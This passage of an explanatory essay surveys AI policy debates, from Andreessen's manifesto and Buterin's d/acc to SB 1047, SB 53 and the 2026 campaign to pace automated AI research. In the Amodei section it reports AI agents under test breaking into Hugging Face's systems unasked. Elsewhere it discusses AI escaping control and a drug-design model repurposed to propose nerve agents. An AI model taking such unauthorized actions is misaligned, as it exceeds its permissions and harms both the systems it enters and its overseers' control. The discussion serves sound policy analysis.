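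Andreessen also asks what evidence would refute the fear of extinction, and how anyone would know a danger zone was near. These are good questions, and a limit on computation was only a rough answer to the second. But his forecast that AI will not destroy the world is just as hard to test in advance.

Much of the essay is about motives. Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for alliances like the one behind the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which sincere reformers supported and smugglers profited from. Andreessen thinks AI safety has both kinds of supporter, and that large companies will use the sincere ones to obtain rules that keep out competitors. That is a reasonable worry about licences, but it is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous, and Andreessen concedes that the Baptists may be right. Jacobs added that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he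 gets richer as AI succeeds.

He proposes a form of targeted risk reduction against misuse, in which governments enforce existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism, and work with companies to build AI defences against cyberattacks and disease. He thinks a ban would fail because AI is only "math and code", so enforcing it would take a world government that monitored every computer. This objection is strong against suppressing models that people can already download, but much weaker against the pause, since training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips that few companies own.

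Andreessen considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He wants companies, scientists and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance". Like the risk-minimizers, he names a catastrophe and puts preventing it ahead of most other goals. His plan would also require considerable central direction, although he thinks governments should leave AI companies alone.

### Growth, markets and enemies

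*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen 2023) followed on 16 October. It consists of short declarations, most beginning "We believe", and draws openly on effective accelerationism. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter name and linked to two of the movement's leaders. His list of "patron saints" includes them alongside Hayek, Postrel and Deutsch. But Andreessen insists that machines work for people, while Verdon accepts a future in which humans in their current form die out.

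The manifesto's main argument concerns growth:

1. Everything good comes from growth, and societies that stop growing eventually collapse.
2. Growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology.
3. Populations in rich countries are shrinking, and natural resources are limited.
4. Technology is therefore the only lasting source of growth, and so of everything good.

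James Pethokoukis, a conservative writer on economic policy, could not find a sentence in the manifesto to disagree with. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he said that the manifesto's account of how productivity raises wages could come from any college textbook. He is largely right about that passage, but no textbook supports step 1, and readers draw too much from step 4. A society that needs technology in general does not necessarily need every technology, or need each one as soon as possible. Cowen's similar argument requires growth to be sustainable, a condition Andreessen leaves out.

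He supports the argument by listing problems that inventions solved, such as darkness with electric light and pandemics with vaccines. Covid-19 vaccines arrived remarkably fast, in under a year, but well over a million people had died of the disease by then. The argument has the same limitation as Deutsch's optimism, since a possible remedy can still come too late.

Andreessen trusts markets to discipline technology, because a seller without buyers must improve the product or close. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is inherently philanthropic. But buyers can't discipline a seller for harm that falls on other people. Suppose a product brings society benefits of 100, of which its maker keeps 2, and does 150 of harm to outsiders. If courts make the company pay for 1 percent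 of the harm, it pays 1.5 and still gains 0.5, while society as a whole loses 50.

The Australian economist John Quiggin thought the picture of willing buyers and sellers did not even fit the internet, where Andreessen made his fortune. Academics developed the internet with public money, and Andreessen's company gave its browser away. Google and Facebook later offered free services and collected their users' data. Users could not tell how much they were giving up in return, which left them badly placed to discipline the companies.

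In the manifesto's section "The Enemy", Andreessen describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralization "against technology and against life". The names he lists for it include "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth". He gives no evidence that these share members or aims, only the remark that many of the ideas derive from communism. But their aims differ, since Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and most people who moderate content on social media have no plans for the long-term future.

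*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) does combine existential risk with limits on growth. It argues that companies in an economy devoted to endless growth will build AI that pursues growth at humanity's expense. It recommends caps on data centres' energy use, nonprofit ownership of AI laboratories, and AI that works as a tool instead of acting on its own. O'Neill and colleagues consider accelerationists' faith in markets even more worrying than their faith in technology. But they report that researchers critical of growth had written almost nothing about AI before, which suggests that Andreessen had grouped together people who barely read one another. They do not show that a different economy would build safer AI, and the Soviet Union built secret biological weapons without any pressure from shareholders.

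Andreessen rejects the precautionary principle because, he says, it would have prevented nearly all progress since fire. This is true only of the strong versions. Quiggin takes the principle to mean that innovators bear the burden of proof, and he would apply it field by field. Most people want proof of safety before a company sells a new medicine, but hardly anyone wants it before a restaurant changes its menu. Quiggin was not convinced by predictions of an AI apocalypse, but he had seen no convincing rebuttal, so he preferred to slow down while the consequences were still reversible.

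Andreessen diagnoses most of the manifesto's other enemies rather than arguing against them. He writes that bad ideas have "captured" his opponents, who suffer from resentment and need help to escape. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) says he "jumps the shark" near the end. He may not have minded, since he told Pethokoukis that he had "amped up the feeling" for one of his intended readers, a 22-year-old deciding whether to start a company. He thought the manifesto would have been worth writing if it produced another dozen Elon Musks.

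### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Andreessen's most quoted claim is that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, and that these deaths are "a form of murder". Pethokoukis called this an obvious truth. Andreessen defended it with an idea from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who warned that people notice the visible effects of a policy and overlook what it prevents. For example, people can see an accident caused by a new machine but can't identify the patients an uninvented drug would have saved. Andreessen considers such deaths "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

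Bastiat's point is sound, and regulators do neglect unseen deaths. But the charge of murder requires several further assumptions, the first being that the benefit is certain. In 2023 nobody knew which cures the next generation of models would help find, or how soon patients would receive them. The proposed pause would also have left existing systems alone, including those already used in medicine. It might still have delayed some cures, because researchers in many fields use general-purpose models.

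A regulator cannot answer the charge of murder by saying that failing to save people is different from killing them because, as Steel pointed out, a ban is also an act, and banning a working cure stops doctors who are willing to help. But murder normally involves an intention to kill or a gross indifference to life, and people who support a pause are trying to prevent deaths. An ambulance driver who slows down on an icy road and reaches the hospital too late is not a murderer, even if the road turns out to have been safe.

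Andreessen's claim that delaying AI is murder also leaves out the people whom a faster schedule might kill. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, and a pause would delay this by six months. About 310,000 people would then die because of the pause. An accident that killed everyone would kill 8 billion people, so the pause would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of such an accident by about 1 in 26,000. If AI would prevent 10 percent of deaths, the pause would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 2,600. Neither figure shows that a pause is right, because a pause might not lower the risk at all, but Andreessen has to argue that it would not rather than just call the delay murder.

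If delaying a life-saving technology is murder, then many people Andreessen admires are also guilty of it. Investors in cryptocurrency, including his own firm, could have put the same money into medical AI.

### Access, money and similar words

Andreessen's access to politicians is well documented and began before the second Trump administration. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, was listening to Andreessen and would host him at his next AI forum. In 2024 Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump, and after the election he said he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida home. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI. Andreessen had also invested in the venture capital fund that JD Vance ran before entering politics.

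Vance, by then vice president, spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He warned that restrictions would unfairly benefit established companies, promised to avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", and said American law would treat "big tech, little tech" alike. He also said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", a line The Spectator put above its transcript. He declined to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025).

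All these themes are in Andreessen's essays, and his firm published a "Little Tech Agenda" in 2024. But the themes are older than the essays. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", a phrase Adam Thierer used as a book title in 2014. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that the Clinton administration of the 1990s would have been comfortable with much of his manifesto. Vance could have taken the ideas from any of these sources, or from his own years as an investor.

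The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* credits the plan to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The plan opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is close to Andreessen's wording of 2023. But rivalry with China had shaped American AI policy for years, and many industries had their own reasons to like the plan. In the White House's list of endorsements, for example, Chevron welcomed the plan's promises of faster permits and more energy.

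The plan also contains measures that fit poorly with the October manifesto, which uses "risk management" as a name for the enemy. Baker Botts' *President Releases America's AI Action Plan* describes a federal programme to test the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Federally funded research institutions must also screen orders for synthetic DNA. Like Andreessen's June essay, the plan rejects general stasis but accepts targeted risk reduction. The government's AI website presents the plan as "America's roadmap to win the race", but it has no legal force of its own and depends on agencies to carry it out.

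Federal officials have had less success in overriding state AI laws. After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on enforcing them, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed that agencies withhold AI funding from states with burdensome rules. It called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy", as quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. That autumn, supporters of an override tried and failed to pass one through a defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law to replace them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general override.

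Andreessen's firm, a16z, openly supported a federal override, so its influence here is easier to document than its influence on Vance's speech. In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that began with more than $100 million in commitments. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a safety law for the largest AI developers. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours regulation, and both sides spent on congressional primaries that year.

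This influence differs from persuasion, because a candidate can drop a safety bill for fear of hostile advertising without believing any of the manifesto. Andreessen's argument about Baptists and bootleggers applies to the committees on both sides, since sincere believers in fast progress can also provide political cover for companies that want fewer rules.

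## Can dangerous technology be slowed without slowing the rest?

Nick Bostrom and, later, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that people can also change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Both sides in the fight over state AI laws, by contrast, tend to treat technology as speeding up or slowing down as a whole. If Bostrom and Buterin are right, a society could hold back a few dangerous inventions and leave everyone else free to experiment, which most dynamists could accept. Biologists have tried this several times since 1974, and California's legislators have tried it twice with AI.

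### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He doubted that any ban on a profitable technology could be fully enforced. A few factories illegally making ozone-depleting chemicals would do little harm, but a single violation of a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. Governments and funders have more influence over when a technology arrives. Bostrom wanted them to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

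In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. For a gas boiler, a better flue makes the boiler safer, a carbon monoxide alarm defends people against it, and a heat pump replaces it. Sandberg also imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Nothing in nature required the opposite order, and vaccination could have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas.

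Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest in *Differential technology development* that research agencies, regulators, philanthropists and companies could each consider the order in which technologies are invented, without a single authority directing them all. For AI, a version of the idea quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk recommends that safety work outpace capability work.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks purely defensive but might tempt its owner to strike first. Bostrom's list of technologies worth hurrying included surveillance and superintelligence, because superintelligence could help people defend themselves against tiny self-copying machines. Nielsen suspects that few people would now put superintelligence on such a list. He considers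 flame-retardant building materials clearly protective, although the flame retardants in Californian furniture were potentially toxic. He concludes that independent evaluators should keep checking whether a technology still belongs on the list.

### Buterin's alternative to Andreessen and to central control

Buterin published the essay "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, as a response to Andreessen's manifesto, according to Fortune (2023). He called his position "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. He would speed up four kinds of protection:

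- sturdier physical infrastructure, such as internet connections that survive a war
- defences against disease, including air filters, quick tests and vaccines that local laboratories can make
- computer security, including cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else
- tools that help people judge information, such as prediction markets and the notes that users of X add to misleading posts

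Buterin shares Andreessen's view that delay does great harm, but thinks the search for profit alone will not produce the right technologies. He points out that the air in rich countries became cleaner because people set out to clean it. He also considers AI a new kind of mind that might displace humans, so he does not expect it to follow the pattern of earlier inventions.

Buterin is equally wary of putting one organization in charge. In nine small online polls in 2023, he asked whether people would prefer advanced AI to be monopolized by one group or delayed for ten years. Delay won every time, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. Most respondents already followed Buterin or similar accounts, but the result suggests that some technology enthusiasts fear monopoly more than delay. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) adds that central institutions are often the source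 of the risk. Its example is Covid-19, which may have come from government-funded research, and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognize as airborne.

The objection Buterin found most persuasive came from people who expect superintelligence within a few years. They argued that air filters and secure software may take decades to spread, so speeding up protection would not be enough. In response, he proposed extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while doing catastrophic harm. That would give a laboratory a reason to secure a DNA synthesizer that an AI could hijack. If liability proved too weak, he wanted to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week, and the permit would have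 to cover every chip or none.

If computing power triples every year, a 90 percent cut returns it to its level of about two years earlier, and a 99 percent cut to that of about four years earlier. Because the chips need three signatures, any one of the three bodies can stop them all. If each body has a 2 percent chance per year of refusing by mistake, the chips will stop wrongly in about 6 percent of years. Buterin would thus create a central authority after all, though its only power would be to stop all the chips, which it could not use to favour its friends.

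Buterin prefers such a brake to a general halt. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a stop to the construction of large AI data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that policymakers should build a "pause button" instead, as Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025) reported. The following March, Sanders announced a bill that his office described as "a reasonable pause". A halt to construction would hold back medical and military uses of AI alike, even if no one had seen signs of danger.

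### Five conditions for targeted restraint

The critics' objections suggest five conditions that a restraint must meet if it is to leave other invention free.

1. **People can name the danger in advance.** Otherwise officials have to guess which inventions will prove harmful, which Popper and Hayek thought impossible.
2. **The danger has a bottleneck that somebody can control.** Sandberg found that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and one body makes the decision. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, but in the 1990s the American government failed to keep strong encryption from spreading, because anyone could copy the code.
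3. **The restraint does not spill over into unrelated work.** Drug laws fail this test badly. Sandberg notes that production and use remain widespread, while scientific research on the drugs fell sharply.
4. **It ends or changes when the evidence does.** Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, cites an American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
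5. **It needs no lasting central authority.** This answers Hanson's fear of a government that nobody can replace.

A restraint can meet all five and still achieve nothing, so the conditions show only whether it is targeted.

### Four attempts in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The group feared that altered gut bacteria might escape and infect people. After the Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules in 1976 for the laboratories it funded, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

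The rules affected harmless work too. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to use a high-security laboratory in England, while its rivals at the company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by using synthetic DNA. But scientists also tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, and found that the bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus did. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years. Insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982.

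In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more contagious in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, including some that aimed to adapt MERS to mice so researchers could test treatments. Officials eventually let ten of the 21 continue. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing such proposals individually.

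The pause applied only to federal funding, so private and foreign laboratories could carry on. The definition of the research it covered also left room for dispute. The NIH decided that experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which it partly funded, fell outside the pause, and critics have argued about that decision since the Covid-19 pandemic. The reviews did not settle the matter, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

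The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its rules have remained strict. Farmers there grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The rules cover a breeding method rather than a specific danger, so a harmless new trait needs the same lengthy approval as a risky one. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that they also cover gene-edited crops, even if the change could have arisen naturally. Negotiators agreed in December 2025 to exempt many of these plants. Meanwhile, European farmers fed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya, so it is hard to argue that the rules protected anyone from eating it.

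**Mirror bacteria.** Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same version of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making bacteria from the opposite versions. Immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, so they might spread without limit through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought nobody could make one for at least ten years. They asked laboratories not to try and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had already given up her work towards a mirror cell.

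They did not object to separate mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body cannot easily break them down. Biologists have since argued about which steps between making a mirror molecule and making a mirror cell should be off limits. A mirror ribosome, the structure that builds proteins, would help manufacturers make such drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a living cell. As of 2026, researchers have given up little by holding back, partly because hardly anybody wanted to make the bacteria. The restraint will be harder to maintain if the necessary parts become cheap.

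### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, and to modified versions that took another $10 million or more. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire auditors and take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The state could have sued developers who did not comply. OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Andreessen's firm and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted harm to small companies and to open models, which anyone may download and change.

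Buterin thought the thresholds protected most open models, since even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below them. But the prediction had some basis, because a developer would have remained responsible for versions that other people modified cheaply, which is a reason not to release a very powerful model openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, even though a smaller model used in a risky setting might be just as dangerous.

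SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the cost threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law requires no audits or shutdown mechanism, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's yearly revenue. Many opponents of this bill warned mainly of conflicting rules across fifty states.

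SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the exodus that critics of SB 1047 had feared has not happened. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and developers have kept releasing more capable models every few months. New York, the state that followed most closely, changed its own bill to resemble California's before enacting it. This does not refute the predictions about SB 1047, which would have required much more.

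It is harder to tell whether SB 53 has made anyone safer. The law has at least given outsiders published safety plans to check companies against. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published plan required. OpenAI denied this and said the plan's wording was ambiguous. State officials will publish their first summary of reported incidents in 2027.

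| Condition | DNA moratorium | Virus pause | European crop rules | Mirror bacteria | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named in advance | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Controllable bottleneck | Yes | Partly | Yes | For now | For now | For now |
| No spillover | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Ends or adjusts on evidence | Yes | Partly | Slowly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
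| No lasting central authority | Yes | Yes | No | So far | Partly | Yes |

The DNA moratorium and the call for restraint on mirror bacteria do best. The scientists who did the work proposed both restraints, and they knew which experiments worried them and what evidence would change their minds. They also had careers to protect, which may explain why the NIH relaxed its rules so soon. Of the two AI bills, SB 53 scores well partly because it restrains so little. Both bills name the harms they are meant to prevent but not the abilities that would cause them, because nobody yet knows which model will have those abilities.

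### Can AI's dangers be separated from its benefits?

Virologists can study influenza without making it more contagious, but AI developers usually train one general model, which then writes software, answers medical questions and might help somebody plan an attack. Slowing that model's development slows all of these uses. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan therefore recommends screening the materials needed to make a virus and checking who orders them instead. He considers a pause in AI development one of the least effective ways to prevent bioterrorism.

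The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial showed that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox. He accepted that some kind of pause might then be justified, provided that models anyone could download were not nearly as capable. He also thinks safety should not depend on AI systems being unable to escape human control, and would let weaker systems spread so that people can build up defences. Cotra doubts that this would work if many powerful systems cooperated against people. Screening virus orders, for example, helps with one route to disaster, but a hostile AI could look for another.

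Useful and harmful abilities can also come from the same research. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had changed a drug-design program that normally avoided toxic molecules to favor them instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be even deadlier.

Some abilities are easier to separate. In 2025 researchers at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models did much worse on questions about the subject and about the same on other tasks, and the subject was hard to teach them later. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, and a much more capable model might infer what the researchers had removed.

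Restricting a dangerous technology can help even if it also slows some useful ones. Suppose again that a dangerous technology would arrive ten years before its antidote, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in each year between. A restriction might delay the dangerous technology by ten years but also delay the antidote, because both depend on some of the same research.

| Delay to the antidote | Years without protection | Chance of survival |
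|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 60 percent |
| None | 0 | 100 percent |
| 5 years | 5 | 77 percent |
| 10 years | 10 | 60 percent |
| 15 years | 15 | 46 percent |

The restriction makes people safer if it delays the danger more than the antidote. If it delays both equally, it only postpones the benefits. The last row is a real possibility because, as Sandberg observes, researchers and companies tend to obey bans while criminals do not. It could also happen with AI if safety researchers need the most capable models for their work. Banning the sale of such a model but letting safety researchers study it would avoid part of the problem, but would not protect anyone if the model escaped during the research.

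Critics also expect narrow rules to widen, and the European court's decision on gene editing is a clear example. A rule can also widen without anyone changing it. If computing gets 30 percent cheaper each year, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 will cost about $12 million in 2030, so a limit set in computing operations will cover much smaller projects. SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies the heaviest duties, but other duties still apply to them.

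The same limit can also miss more of the danger over time. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with a twenty-seventh as many, far below the threshold. Buterin made a similar complaint about SB 1047, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had trained a leading model for about $6 million.

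Rules have also narrowed. The NIH relaxed its restrictions on DNA research, more than a dozen bills to regulate that research failed in Congress in the late 1970s, and California replaced SB 1047 with a milder law, SB 53. The NIH could revise its own rules, and laboratories pressed it to do so, whereas changing Europe's crop rules required agreement among many governments whose voters distrusted the crops. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. AI companies have ample money to lobby for looser rules, so California's limits may be more likely to weaken than to spread.

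## The 2026 dispute over slowing automated AI research

California's legislators chose which AI models to regulate mainly by the computing power used to train them. In 2026 attention turned to the research that produces the models, because AI systems were doing a growing share of it. If each system helps build a better one and the gains compound, a process called recursive self-improvement, progress might become too fast for anyone to check. Many of the people who now wanted a way to slow that progress worked for the leading AI companies, so it was hard for dynamists to accuse them of opposing technology.

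### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The "frontier" is the industry's name for the most capable AI systems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Its argument runs as follows:

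1. AI could make the future much better, but nobody can guarantee that it will.
2. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. There is a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it.
3. Society may need to buy time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone together.
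5. The US government should therefore support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter's signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, so people could sign even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is or when a slowdown might be necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

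Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. These figures are weak evidence of what employees who didn't sign thought, since the organizers seem to have mainly approached senior people.

Some people who fear AI more thought the letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, compared its opening to a statement by engineers about a bridge. If some engineers put the chance of collapse at 2 to 20 percent and others at over 90 percent, he argued, officials would close the bridge immediately rather than begin by praising the better commutes it could provide.

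### Amodei's plan and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

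Amodei had seen little point in the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in important ways, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

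- Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

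Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting the training of models or technical progress.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed the same day and also promised to admit evaluators. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, although his company's chief scientist had signed the letter. Kumar, another executive, argued against pacing in Time magazine's *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*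 (2026).

David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He wanted product liability, rather than a system of official approval, to discipline the companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

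The challenge is a fair test of sincerity, but a sincere company could still fail it. A company that slows down alone loses its lead, and the world may be no safer, which is why the signatories wanted a joint arrangement. Companies can still take some steps without losing much, and Anthropic has since begun to work with outside evaluators.

China's government was less receptive to Amodei's essay than his American rivals were. Amodei wanted China's cooperation but also wanted to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States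 was withholding computing power. Trump played down the need to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", but his administration soon agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Amodei accepted that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers would overtake them. He ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. However, it is harder for inspectors to see what a data centre is being used for than it was to count missile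 silos.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and control over the pace of the most capable systems. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thought it was possible to build AI safely. He wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He rejected Sacks's view that liability is enough, but wanted companies to remain liable even if they complied with the new rules.

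### How pacing would work

Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve future models. Suppose the next generation of AI takes eight months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before because better AI does more of the work. Ten generations would arrive within 16 months. If developers had to wait two months before using each new model for research, and made no progress in the meantime, the tenth would arrive after about 34 months. The wait adds relatively little when a generation takes many months to build, but it accounts for most of the time once a generation takes days.

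In practice, the delay would be shorter because developers would keep working with their older models. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland 2026). It also assessed two steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily: a trial of a 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay to one training run.

The same group's own proposal would limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log everything it runs on its chips, classify the work and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for other research, such as safety. They would cap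 capabilities research at 15 percent and let the company use the rest for customers and safety.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research | about 1 year |

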